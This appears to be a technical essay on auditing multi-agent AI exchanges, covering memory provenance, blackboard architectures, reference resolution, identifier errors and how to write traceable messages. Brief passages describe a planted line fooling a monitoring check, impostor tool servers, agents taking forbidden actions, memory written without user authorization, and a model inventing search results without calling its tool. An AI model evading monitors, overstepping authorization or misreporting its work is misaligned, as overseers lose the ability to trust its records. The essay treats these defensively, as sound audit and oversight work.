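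In a test of the whole process, from history to action, one model wrote the memories and another predicted the labels. The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorized tasks without labels and 140 with them. The benchmark used the simple rule that a claim was authorized only if the user had made or endorsed it. Labels may be harder to predict in a company where some databases are authoritative and several people can give approval.

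A reviewer can't assume that a memory about a user's wishes came from the user. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them silently and without the user's authorization. The entry "Borel is an approved supplier" is good evidence of what the agent read before the 10:07 edit, but not evidence that anyone at the office approved Borel.

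Tracing the note to the sales quote requires a record of the merge. Without one, the history of a merged entry may begin at the merge, with no link to the entries that went into it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging the IDs of the source passages and of any entries the merge replaced, and keeping the original conversation turns for as long as the memory built from them exists. Google Cloud's revisions cover part of this by showing what the system extracted and merged at each step.

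Margalit and colleagues tested such records across several agents by creating 50 chains of entries, each four steps deep, in which every entry derived from the one before. They reconstructed all 50 chains from MemClaw's records, with the right writer at each step. However, their test program created the links, and an agent in ordinary use may fail to record which entries it drew on.

### Blackboard systems

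In some systems, shared memory replaces most messages. In a blackboard system, agents post requests, partial results and corrections to a common store, the blackboard, and read it to decide what to do. The idea comes from 1980s AI research. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) credits Hayes-Roth (1985) and Nii (1986), while *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 paper by Erman and colleagues. The design was based on a group of experts around a real blackboard, each adding what they could until they reached a decision. In the early systems, the experts were separate program modules that didn't need to know about one another, because they interacted only through changes to the board.

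Han and Zhang rebuilt this design with language models in LbMAS. In each round, a control unit reads the board and chooses which agents will act. Each chosen agent receives the whole board in its prompt and posts its output to the board. The agents have no memories of their own and never contact each other directly. The process ends when an agent called the decider finds a solution or after a set number of rounds (four in the experiments).

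A transcript of direct messages from LbMAS would be empty, but a reviewer who can rebuild the board at a given moment has most of what an agent received at that point, which is more than the stored records of many other systems provide. The final board isn't enough to rebuild earlier versions, because a cleaner agent removes posts it considers useless or redundant, and agents whose posts conflict can debate in a private space and then post only their new positions. Suppose a planner posts a wrong price, a critic objects, and the cleaner deletes the planner's post. The final board then contains the critic's objection but not the post with the price.

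LbMAS adds each agent's output to the board before the next agent runs, so two agents in the same round see different versions of the board. A reviewer therefore needs the sequence of posts and deletions, because a copy of the board from the end of each round would miss some of the states that agents saw.

Salemi and colleagues use a blackboard to find relevant files in large, disorganized collections. The main agent posts a request without addressing it to anyone. Helper agents, each responsible for a group of files or for searching the web, decide whether to answer. On three benchmarks, the system's success rate was 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. *ARIADNE* (2026) uses a blackboard to write programs for coding competitions.

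In the file-finding system, the helpers' answers go to a separate response board that only the main agent can read, which prevents the helpers from influencing one another. A reviewer needs both boards, but if an answer is missing, only the helper's own log would show whether it judged its files irrelevant or crashed. The helpers answer from an analysis of their files that they made before the request arrived. If a file has changed since that analysis, the answer reflects its old contents, so the analysis also belongs in the reviewer's inventory.

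### How rarely research deals with audits

Research on agent memory has paid much less attention to these records than to memory itself. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works by what they do with stored state. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, 88 with auditing and 27 with rollback, which repairs the effects of bad state. Among the 23 works that are mainly about multi-agent and shared state, 18 deal with writing, 8 with auditing and none with rollback.

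These counts probably overstate the support for audits, since a work can touch on auditing without providing a usable record. The survey searched specifically for work on governance and recovery, so it is less likely to have overlooked such work. It describes the counts as estimates from a sample of the field. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

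Commercial services from Anthropic, Google Cloud and Mem0 offer a history of changes, so a reviewer who acts in time has a fair chance of finding version 4 of the exclusions. Proving that the purchasing agent read version 4 is harder, because that depends on whether the harness logged the read at 10:09.

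## Checking that a reference leads to the right content

A reviewer who has found a shortlist, a tool result or an old memory entry still has to check that it is the one the message refers to. A dead link produces an error, but a path can open a later version of a file without any sign that it is the wrong version. Counting the references that open therefore overstates how much of an exchange a reviewer can trust.

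### Seven possible outcomes

An attempt to resolve a reference can end in seven ways.

| Outcome | Sign that reveals it | What the reviewer may still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A hash or version number logged at the time matches the content | What the agent had to work with |
| Opened, version unproven | The content opens, but no record fixes its version | What the agent probably had, which is too weak a basis for blame |
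| Changed | The hash differs, or the edit history shows different text at the time | That today's content isn't what the agent had |
| Expired | The server reports an expiry or deletion, or returns "not found" for something the trace shows it created | That the referent existed, plus whatever earlier tool results reveal about it |
| Access refused | The server returns a permission error | Nothing about the content, though the agent's own login may have worked |
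| Ambiguous | Two or more referents fit the name or description | Whatever is true of all of them |
| Never existed | The server's complete records lack the identifier, and no earlier message or result contains it | That the agent used a wrong identifier |

The outcome records the final result of the reviewer's check, not the first attempt. A changed file counts as verified once the reviewer has recovered the old version and matched it to the log.

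A reader can sometimes answer a question without resolving an ambiguous reference. If two notes could each be "the exclusions we agreed" and both rule out refurbished toner, then an order for refurbished toner broke the agreement, whichever note the coordinator meant.

Three of the outcomes are easy to confuse, because a server may return the same "not found" for a basket that has expired, one that never existed, and one that the caller isn't allowed to see. Alexander advises developers to write errors such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired" instead of "invalid argument", so that a model creates a new basket. This wording also helps a reviewer. Without it, the reviewer can still confirm that the basket existed by finding the call that created it in the trace.

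### What a matching hash proves

A content hash gives the strongest check if the harness computed it when the agent read the content. For example, a reviewer can hash a copy of /work/shortlist.csv with the same function and compare the result with the hash logged when the purchasing agent read the file. Identical files produce the same hash, and with SHA-256 the chance that a different file matches by accident is negligible. Some logs keep only the first few characters of a hash, which weakens the check. Four hexadecimal characters allow 65,536 values, so about one wrong file in 65,536 would match.

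A matching hash proves that the reviewer has the same bytes the harness hashed. It doesn't prove that the model saw the whole file, because the harness may have given it only a preview. It also doesn't prove that the coordinator meant this file or that the prices in it were correct.

The hash has to be stored where the agents can't write. If it is in a text file beside the shortlist, an agent that replaces the shortlist can replace the hash as well.

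A hash mismatch shows that a file changed, but not how much. Saving a file with different line endings changes its hash just as deleting half its rows does, so the reviewer needs the old copy to see the extent of the change. Software that scores the similarity of the two copies can mislead. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) used four standard measures to compare old and new web pages. Three of the four scored their example sentences, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds", as identical. A note that changed from "allow Acme, exclude Borel" to "allow Borel, exclude Acme" could pass such a test, so reading both versions of a short text is safer.

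### Comparing write times with read times

If nobody logged a hash, the times of the last change and the read may be enough. For example, if a store last changed an entry at 9:40 and the agent read it at 10:09, the current text is what the agent read. With the order from Borel, by contrast, the change came after the read.

This check depends on the recorded times being right. Copying a file can give it a new date, and restoring a backup can give it an old one. Jones and colleagues tested the dates and version tags that web servers report. Of 120,734 pairs of archived snapshots that the servers had marked as unchanged, 1,353 (1.1%) differed on at least one similarity measure. A server's report that a page is unchanged is therefore good evidence, though weaker than a matching hash.

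### Matching a result to the call that produced it

A reviewer can also have the right content but match it to the wrong request. If the purchasing agent looks up two baskets at once, the results may arrive in either order. A reviewer who matches results to requests by position could then attribute one basket's contents to the other. Matching them by call ID avoids this mistake.

Call IDs also help against false claims about where content came from. Suppose the research agent opens a supplier's page that contains the line "Source: office purchasing policy, approved by finance." Whoever wrote the page could have put anything there. But the harness, which made the call, attaches its own label, such as "web page, call 17", and the page's author can't change it.

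Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Kekatos and colleagues that replayed logged agent runs through a monitoring program. Planting a single line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to a call that the harness had actually issued fixed this. The harness's label is still evidence only of where the content came from, so a correctly labeled supplier's page can contain a false price.

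### Asking the server that issued the identifier

The issuing server may be the only place to check a basket. The reviewer needs an account with suitable access and should use only calls that read data. This restriction matters most on servers without logins, where, as Alexander points out, the server can check only whether the caller has the handle. Anyone with the transcript could then open or empty the basket. The server returns the basket's current state, so the reviewer still has to compare times or versions.

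The server itself may also be the wrong one. *ProbeID* (2026) tests agents on 16 tasks in which an impostor replaces a genuine tool server and returns some wrong values. Repeating the agents' calls on the genuine servers with the same arguments showed that the impostors had returned wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls. An identity check, which sends test questions to a server before it is trusted, reduced this to 20 of 1,159 calls.

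One of the tools that still passed was stateful, and the test questions were about an object that had never been created. Similarly, testing a shop's server with a made-up basket ID shows how the server handles a bad ID but reveals little about what it returns for a real basket.

### Identifiers that a model miscopied or invented

Alexander writes that a model using handles can fail by producing a slightly wrong ID or by losing the ID when compaction removes it from the conversation. He argues that current models already carry file paths, commit hashes and similar identifiers reliably, but he gives no measurements.

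The evidence on plain copying supports him. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy random strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials at each length. The models were almost always right. A UUID, a common kind of random identifier, has only 36 characters, so length shouldn't be an obstacle.

The same models often failed on long runs of one repeated letter, either stopping early or carrying on too long. Guo and colleagues explain that models seem to copy by matching what they have already written to the same passage in the source and taking the next piece. This works when a few characters are enough to identify the place, so a list of near-identical product codes could be harder to copy than random strings, although they didn't test this. Their models also copied each string right after reading it,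 while an agent may need a handle an hour and 200 tool calls later.

Long lists are harder, at least for older and smaller models. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on copying decimal numbers of about 28 digits into Python code. With 100 numbers, the models copied every number correctly in 44% of runs under one set of instructions and 39% under another. gpt-oss-120b was perfect in every run, while six of the other models never were. No run was perfect with 300 or 500 numbers. Limits on output length may partly explain this, since the best run with 500 numbers stopped at 271.

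Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) reported that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even simple numbers, significantly reduced Claude's hallucinations in retrieval tasks. It gave no figure, and models have improved since. The post also describes tools that can return a short response without IDs, which in one example cut the length from 206 tokens to 72. An agent that receives the short version has no ID to pass on, so it must call the tool again or guess.

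Together, these results make Alexander's claim credible for a capable model that carries one or two handles it has read recently. They support the claim less strongly for long lists of handles, small models and long runs.

### What a wrong identifier opens

The harm from a miscopied ID depends on how the server generates its IDs. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists the kinds of IDs that deployed tools expose to agents, including sequential ticket numbers, IDs based on creation time, and IDs with random parts.

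If a project has issues numbered from 1 to 5,000, an agent that writes 421 instead of 412 will open a real issue and get no error. Random IDs are much safer. The ID bsk_a1b2c3 has six characters after its prefix. If a server picks each one at random from 26 letters and 10 digits, the number of possible IDs is

36⁶ = 2,176,782,336

If there are a million baskets, a random wrong ID would match one of them about once in 2,200 tries. The server should then refuse access if the basket belongs to somebody else. For servers without logins, Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits, which makes an accidental match practically impossible.

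A model is less likely to get Anthropic's simple numbers wrong, but when it does, the wrong number is more likely to lead to real content, and the reviewer may not notice the error.

A reviewer who can see the tool calls can look for wrong IDs by searching the earlier messages and results for each identifier an agent used. An exact match means the agent copied the identifier correctly, though it may have picked the wrong one. If there is only a close match, such as bsk_a1b2c3 when the agent used bsk_a1b3c2, the agent probably miscopied it. If nothing resembles the identifier, the agent may have invented it, or it may have come from a memory, an instruction or an earlier conversation outside the log. The reviewer should rule out those sources before recording that the referent never existed.

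### Identifiers lost in compaction

Alexander calls compaction the harder case. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents such as Claude Code and Codex build each new summary on the previous one. If a summary omits a handle, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent comes across it again.

Identifiers that exist only in the conversation are most at risk. In a case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent repairing software had found the helper function it needed but hadn't used it in any edit when compaction began. If the agent had already written the function's name into a file, it could have read the name there after compaction. A basket ID is also at risk if the agent hasn't saved it anywhere.

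Some summaries keep identifiers but drop content. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes one run in which compaction reduced the context from 241,978 tokens to 23,297. The summary kept the file paths but dropped the full text of a response describing what was on the screen. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code re-reads up to five recent files after compaction, but a file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path.

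These cases don't show how often this happens. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well compaction preserves constraints set by users, such as "don't email the client". About 90% survived on one dataset with a context of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the context grew. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the average across that study's tests was 17%. Handles might survive more often than constraints, because a summarizer can copy them exactly, or less often, because a random string looks unimportant. Shah and Kathrotia propose measuring how many identifiers survive but report no rate.

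The check is fast because software only has to compare the identifiers present before and after compaction. In Shah and Kathrotia's prototype, the record and checks for each compaction took a median of 82 microseconds. If nobody made such a comparison, an unexplained second call to create_basket soon after compaction is a good clue that the agent lost the first basket's ID.

### Dead and changed links in scholarly articles

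Links in scholarly articles give some sense of the problem's scale. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,059,742 links from articles published from 1997 to 2012 in arXiv, Elsevier's journals and PubMed Central. It covered links to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs, and left out links to other articles. The researchers requested every page, followed any redirects, and retried the failures two weeks later.

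*Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) summarizes the results. The table gives the share of links that were dead.

| Collection | Articles from 2012 | Articles from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 13% | 18% |
| Elsevier | 22% | 41% |
| PubMed Central | 14% | 36% |

The study is better known for finding that one article in five suffers from "reference rot", meaning that at least one of its links was dead or had no archived copy from within 14 days of publication. Among articles with at least one link, the proportion was seven in ten.

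Jones and colleagues used the same links to find out how many pages had changed. They needed to know what each page contained when the article appeared, so they searched 19 web archives for one snapshot from before publication and one from after. If the two snapshots had identical text on all four similarity measures, they took that text to be what the author had cited. They found such matching snapshots for 313,591 links, about 30% of the total.

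In August 2015 they compared those snapshots with the live pages. For 67,071 links there was no live page. Of the 241,091 pages they could compare, 184,065 had changed:

184,065 / 241,091 = 76%

The 76% figure counts pages with any difference in the text, however small. For articles from 2012, only about a quarter of the links led to an unchanged page. When Jones and colleagues also accepted pages with a similarity score above 80 out of 100, the share rose to about 60% for Elsevier and PubMed Central and 70% for arXiv, so many of the changes were probably minor. But the method excluded pages that changed around the time of publication. These may well be the pages that change most, so the true share of changed pages could be higher than 76%.

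The percentages shouldn't be applied to agents, because the links were years old and the people who ran the cited websites had little reason to preserve them for readers of the articles. An office controls its own files and can keep every version, but its agents may rewrite a shared file within minutes, and a basket may expire within a day.

The pattern is more likely to carry over. Among the links with a reliable snapshot, changed pages outnumbered missing ones by nearly three to one. Jones and colleagues point out that readers get a clear error when a page is missing, but when it has changed they may believe they are reading what the author cited. A reviewer can make the same mistake when a file or memory entry has changed since an agent cited it.

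### Scoring an exchange

To measure how well the references in a set of messages can be resolved, a reviewer can take a sample of them and count each outcome separately. For example, a hypothetical sample could contain 100 references from 25 messages with four references each.

| Outcome | References |
|---|---|
| Verified | 58 |
| Opened, version unproven | 17 |
| Changed | 8 |
| Expired | 6 |
| Access refused | 4 |
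| Ambiguous | 5 |
| Never existed | 2 |

A script that only tests whether a reference opens something would report 88%, because it would count the changed and ambiguous references. A reviewer can rely on 58% of the references, or at most 75% if every unproven version turns out to be right.

The separate counts also help identify what to fix. Granting a permission may be enough to resolve the four refusals, and future messages need version numbers to avoid more cases like the 17 unproven versions. The two references that never existed were the agents' errors, which better storage wouldn't have prevented.

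Even an honest rate per reference makes an exchange look better than it is, because a reviewer often needs several references to understand one message. If each reference resolves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* references in a message resolve is *pⁿ*. At 90% per reference, that gives

0.9³ = 0.73

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

A message with three references is fully resolvable 73% of the time, and one with ten only 35% of the time. For 90% of ten-reference messages to be fully resolvable, each reference would have to resolve about 99% of the time.

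However, references often fail together. If ten references point into one folder and someone deletes it, all ten fail at once. Failures can also be spread out, for example if every message includes one link to a page that changes daily. So the same 90% rate can produce very different results.

| References per message | Failures fall in the same messages | Failures are independent | Failures are spread as evenly as possible |
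|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |

In Haque and colleagues' copying tests with lists of 100 numbers, Llama 3.3 copied 99.7% of the numbers correctly and DeepSeek-R1 copied 97.4%, but only 66.5% of Llama's runs were perfect, compared with 94.5% of DeepSeek's. Llama's errors were scattered across many runs, while DeepSeek's were concentrated in a few very bad ones. If DeepSeek's errors had been independent, only about 7% of its runs would have been perfect.

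In the *ProbeID* test, only 6.3% of the calls involved wrong values, but these affected 15 of the 16 tasks because the tasks averaged 92 calls each.

The reviewer should therefore count the fully verified messages directly. If references in the invented sample failed independently, all four would be verified in about 11% of messages (0.58⁴), or roughly three of the 25. Suppose the actual count is nine, because most of the failures came from one memory store that overwrites its entries. The reviewer would then report that 58% of references and 36% of messages were fully verified, and name the store.

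If the review has a narrower question, the reviewer can score each message only on the references that could change the answer.

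## Writing messages whose references can be followed later

The coordinator could have saved the reviewer much of the work on the purchasing order by including the exclusions and the version of the shortlist in its message. It could look up both when it sent the instruction, and including them would have taken a few more words. Designers can't guarantee that a model will include such details, but they control its instructions, the message format and what its tools return.

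### Paste, summarize or point

There are four main ways for one agent to pass a piece of content to another.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the content | The recipient and any later reader have the exact text | It is expensive if long, and the copy can go out of date |
| Summarize it | The recipient can act on a short text without opening anything | The summary may omit what matters, with no way back to the original |
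| Point to it | It costs very little, however long the content is | The recipient may not open it, or the content may change |
| Point to it, with a short description and a content hash | A reader can tell what the content is about and check a copy of it | The description may be wrong, and somebody still has to keep the content |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar choice for conversation history, where an agent can receive all of it, a summary, or the most relevant excerpts. A coordinator can excerpt files too, for example by pasting the three rows of a table that matter and pointing to the rest.

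Size usually determines whether a message includes content or points to it. Google Cloud's documentation for A2A advises sending small files as bytes and having the agent read large ones from an address, but it gives no cutoff. Solace Agent Mesh keeps small text results in the conversation and saves a copy as an artifact. This works well for short text because the recipient gets the content and a later reader can refer to a numbered version of it.

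### What a long table costs

Suppose the 340 offers behind the shortlist make a table of 20,000 tokens, and the coordinator pastes it into its messages to four agents. Each agent works for 15 turns, and every turn sends the whole context to the model again:

20,000 × 4 × 15 = 1,200,000 input tokens

A 60-token reference in the same place costs far less:

60 × 4 × 15 = 3,600 input tokens

Each reading of the table adds another 20,000 tokens, provided the harness drops the table from the context afterward. If all four agents read it once, the total is

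3,600 + 4 × 20,000 = 83,600

or about a fourteenth of the cost of pasting. The agents would have to open the table on practically every turn before pointing became more expensive. The saving does depend on dropping the table, though. An agent that opens it on the first turn and keeps it uses as many tokens as if the coordinator had pasted it.

These figures leave out caching, in which a provider stores input it has already processed and charges less when the same input comes again. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each agent then pays the full price for the table once and a tenth of it on the other 14 turns:

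4 × 20,000 × (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 192,000

With caching, pasting the table costs the equivalent of 192,000 full-price tokens, so pointing to it saves a little over half instead of 93%. The cached table still takes up 20,000 tokens of each agent's context window.

Referring to a short text takes more tokens than quoting it. "No refurbished toner, and nothing from Halden Supplies" is about a dozen tokens long, so a 60-token reference to it would be about five times as long, and an agent would use more tokens to open the note.

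### What belongs in the message itself

Short content that decides what the recipient does should be in the message. The exclusions are short, and they determine what the office buys.

If the coordinator only points to them, the purchasing agent may never look at them. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared pasting a simulator's output into an agent's context with saving it to a file for the agent to open. In one case, GPT-5.1 did not open the saved report. It took the same result, given with more digits, from a second file, truncated it and chose the wrong answer. Developers who write tool output to files report the token savings, but the effect on accuracy is less clear, according to the paper.

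Instructions can also be too short to act on. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent sent instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

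*What Should Agents Say?* measured what happens when messages leave out this kind of information. Two agents each had half of the passages for a question and had to combine what they found. Their messages had fields for the action taken or needed, the evidence behind it, and the result. The table shows how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did on one set of questions. F1 measures how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

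| Fields in the message | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Action, evidence and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| Evidence and result | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| Action and result | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

Leaving out the action and the evidence made the answers worse and increased token use by 12.9%. A stronger model might guess more of what is missing, so the loss may be smaller. The test measured only the agents' performance, but a reviewer also needs the action and the evidence, because a result alone doesn't show the sender's goal or what it relied on.

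Pasted text also stays the same if the memory entry later changes. In the order from Borel, another agent changed the exclusions two minutes after the coordinator sent its message. If the coordinator had pasted the exclusions into the message, the purchasing agent would have avoided Borel, and a reviewer could have seen why from the transcript. But if the change was a proper correction, the purchasing agent would have followed an outdated rule. The coordinator can allow for both cases by pasting the text, naming the memory entry it came from, and telling the recipient what to do if the two differ.

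### The parts of a good reference

For content that is too long to paste, a complete reference has eight parts.

| Part | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | File | Shows what sort of thing to look for |
| Name | shortlist.csv | Identifies it within its store |
| Where to resolve it | The office artifact store, session ctx-supplies-12 | Shows where the name applies |
| Version pin | Version 2 | Fixes which state the sender meant |
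| Content hash | The file's SHA-256 hash | Lets a reader check a copy |
| Author | The research agent | Shows whom to ask, and whose claims these are |
| Time | November 3, 9:42 | Places it before or after other events |
| Description | "12 products, with the lowest list price found for each" | Helps a reader decide whether to open it |

The name, the location and the version pin matter most, because without them a reader may be unable to find the right content. I would put the description next, since a reader can still learn something from it after the content is gone.

 

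A message can often omit the author and time if the store records them. Solace Agent Mesh, for example, stores each version's size, file type, time and source alongside it. The hash is most useful where agents can overwrite a file without creating a new version.

Existing formats have fields for only some of these parts. A resource link in the Model Context Protocol has an address and a name, and can include a description, a file type and the time of the last change, but it has no version field. An A2A artifact has an ID, a name and an optional description, according to Google Cloud. Designers can add the missing parts to the metadata or the text.

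Software should fill in the identifiers, versions, hashes and times, because a model may not use them consistently. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code fails after making only some of its intended changes to outside data. The agent then rewrites the code and continues. They estimate that 24.6% of these partial failures led to a recovery that did lasting harm. One possible remedy is to give each operation an identifier so that the server can recognize a repeat. In a pilot with 17 episodes and one model, identifiers supplied by the model brought no detectable improvement, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it tried again. The pilot is too limited to show how common this problem is, but having the server or harness issue the identifier avoids it.

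### Three ways to name content

A name can stay the same while the content changes, it can include a version number, or software can compute it from the content.

| Naming scheme | Example | What a reader gets a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed name | /work/shortlist.csv | Whatever the file contains by then |
| Numbered version | shortlist.csv, version 2 | The same content, if the store still has it |
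| Name computed from the content | A commit hash, such as e4c19d7, in the version-control system Git | The same content, or nothing |

Fixed names are suitable when the recipient should always have the latest content, such as the office's current opening hours, but they are a poor choice for a message that someone may later use as evidence.

Numbered versions are easy to read and put in order. In Google's ADK, saving a file returns its new version number, and an agent can later load that version by its number. The coordinator should use the number the save returned rather than look up the latest version afterward, because another agent may have saved a newer one in between. ADK typically counts from 0, so version 2 is the third version, and someone reading a message that mentions "the third version" could open the wrong one.

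A version number is also meaningful only within one store. ADK and Solace Agent Mesh both offer in-memory storage, which loses its files when the program restarts. The next file saved under the same name would presumably be version 0 again, so an old reference could lead to new content without any error.

A hash, which is a name computed from the content, avoids this because different content gets a different hash. But a hash doesn't show which of two versions is newer, and people can't tell from it what the content is. Every edit also changes the hash, so agents still need a fixed name to find the latest version. The three schemes therefore work well together. Agents can use a fixed name to find the file, a version number to cite it and a hash in the metadata to check it.

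Using any of these names doesn't prevent the content from being deleted. The delete tool in Solace Agent Mesh removes every version of a file at once, including any that a message has cited.

### Why finished A2A tasks are safe to cite

A2A similarly makes finished tasks permanent. Once a task completes, fails, or is canceled or rejected, it can't restart, and any follow-up becomes a new task with its own ID.

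In an example from the A2A Protocol, Task 2 books a hotel, and Task 4 later adds a spa reservation to that booking. Because the spa request has its own task, a message that cites Task 2 still refers only to the hotel request and its result. If tasks could restart, the spa request might have reopened Task 2, and the same ID would cover both requests. Citing just one of them would then require giving a range of messages within the task.

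The rule also links each output to a single task. Agents can keep adding messages and tasks to a context, so task-quotes-31 is a better citation for the purchasing order than ctx-supplies-12.

A task is protected from change only after it ends, so the coordinator should wait before citing the result of a task that is still running or waiting for a user's answer or login. An agent may also reply with a plain message and create no task. Designers who want every reply to have a task ID can build agents that always return a task, which the protocol allows even for simple requests.

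The rule also doesn't protect content stored elsewhere, such as a web page that the task's output only links to, and the server may stop providing the task. A2A's TaskNotFoundError covers both tasks that don't exist and tasks that aren't accessible, so it is as ambiguous as a shop server's "not found". A finished task is safe to cite because its ID won't later refer to different work, but someone still has to keep its contents.

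### The MCP proposal's advice on handles

A basket can't be permanent in this way, because agents need to add and remove items. Alexander's proposal instead gives advice on keeping handles usable, controlling who can use them and making failures clear. The Model Context Protocol specification repeats much of this advice but doesn't require servers to follow it.

Handles should be opaque, meaning that they reveal nothing about what they refer to. A model that sees a name such as cart_user42_2026-03-11 may guess the name of another cart, but a handle such as bsk_a1b2c3 gives it no pattern to guess from.

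The server should also check permission on every call, because handles end up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to subagents. Alexander compares them to the IDs of Google Docs, which appear in web addresses and browser histories. Knowing the ID isn't enough to open a private document, because Google also checks who is asking. If a server has no logins and the handle alone gives access, operators should protect transcripts that contain it as they would a password. The Agentic AI Foundation also recommends that servers treat handles as untrusted input, because they arrive as arguments that a model can see and pass around.

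The description of the tool that creates a basket should state how long baskets last, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". A model can then see the limit when it decides whether to create a basket, which it couldn't if the limit were only in the server's documentation. A reviewer with only the transcript can't see the tool description, so the coordinator should repeat the limit in its message. Each use of the basket restarts the 24 hours, so there is no fixed expiry date.

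When a basket has expired, the server should report this in a tool execution error, because the specification says clients should pass such errors to the model. Passing on protocol errors, which concern the form of the request, is optional. If the purchasing agent then creates a new basket for the order, it should give the new handle in its reply, because the coordinator's message doesn't mention that basket.

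Alexander makes the client responsible for keeping handles through compaction. Other records of past work also need to survive it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, describes a case in which the compacted summary omitted an agent's earlier file edits, and the agent made a new plan instead of continuing from them. A harness can reduce the risk of such omissions by keeping a list of the handles in use and adding it back to the context after each compaction. If the server offers a tool that lists the baskets a caller has created, the agent could also use it to recover lost handles.

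Alexander also recommends letting the creation tool take settings as arguments, as in create_context(cluster="staging"), instead of creating an empty object and configuring it afterward. This saves a call and means the object never exists half-configured. A reviewer can also see both the handle and the object's settings from one call and its result.

### Putting a description beside an opaque handle

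The qualities that make a handle safe also make it uninformative to a reviewer. Anthropic's advice on tool design favors meaningful names but is inconsistent about UUIDs. Its 2025 post on writing tools lists them among the technical identifiers to avoid, while its *Define tools* page recommends "semantic, stable identifiers" and includes UUIDs among them. Both pages are about what helps the model, and a person reading a transcript learns no more from a UUID than from bsk_a1b2c3.

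A server can meet both needs by returning an opaque handle and a readable label, such as "Office supplies, November", which agents can pass on together. If the server uses only the handle to find the basket, nobody can gain access by guessing a label. But anyone who sees the label can read it, so "Supplies for closing the Leeds office" would be a bad choice if the closure were confidential.

A description written by a model may also be wrong. If the coordinator had copied the research agent's mistaken claim about "the cheapest offer" into its reference, it would have passed the error on to every later reader. A model can even describe content it never opened. The study of bug reports includes a case where a model made up web search results without calling the search tool.

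Software can supply facts it can compute, such as the row count and column names. The reference should show who wrote the rest of the description and which version of the file it describes, since "12 products" may be false of the next version. A reviewer can use the description to decide whether to open the file, but should check the file before relying on the description.

### The purchasing message, rewritten

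The coordinator's original message was "Order the items in /work/shortlist.csv, apply the exclusions we agreed, and use basket bsk_a1b2c3." A version that a reviewer could follow later might read:

> Order every product in the shortlist, in the quantities listed there, except refurbished toner and anything sold by Halden Supplies. Don't substitute other products for the excluded ones.
>
> These exclusions are complete. I copied them from version 1 of the shared memory entry supply-exclusions, which I saved at 9:10 on November 3. If the entry has changed when you read this, ask me before ordering.
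>
> The shortlist is version 2 of the file shortlist.csv in the office artifact store, session ctx-supplies-12. The research agent saved it at 9:42 on November 3 as an output of task-quotes-31. It has 12 rows, one per product, with the lowest list price found for each, before delivery charges.
>
> The basket is bsk_a1b2c3, labeled "Office supplies, November", on the Paperline shop server (shop-02 in our server list). I created it at 9:50 for this order, using the office-purchasing account, and it is empty. It expires after 24 hours without use.
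>
> Deliver to 14 Mill Lane, second floor. You don't need any earlier messages for this order. Reply with the order number, the products you left out, and the basket you used if it was not this one.

The harness adds the shortlist's full hash to the metadata so the model doesn't have to copy it. The purchasing agent's code can read the product codes directly from the file. The twelve rows are short enough to paste, but a model might make a mistake retyping the codes.

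The new message has about 200 words, compared with 14 in the original. It is roughly 300 tokens, so resending it over 15 turns uses about 4,500 tokens, less than a quarter of the 20,000 needed to read the table once. The longer message fills in much of the reviewer's inventory.

| Reference in the inventory | What the message now gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| /work/shortlist.csv | The version, its location and its hash | Whether the store still has that version |
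| bsk_a1b2c3 | The server, the creator, the purpose and the contents at sending | Whether anyone changed the basket before checkout |
| "the items" | Every row, in the listed quantities, minus the exclusions | Whether the listed quantities were right |
| "the exclusions we agreed" | The full text and its source | Whether the office approved them |
| contextId: ctx-supplies-12 | A statement that the order needs no earlier messages | Whether the harness loaded some anyway |
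| referenceTaskIds: task-quotes-31 | The output that the coordinator meant | The offers that the research agent's code left out |
| Delivery address | The address | Whether it was correct |
| Login at the shop | The account that created the basket | Whether the purchasing agent used it, and what it allowed |

A reviewer can now compare this message and version 2 of the shortlist with the shop's order record to check whether the order followed the instruction. They still need the 340 offers to find out whether the office overpaid.

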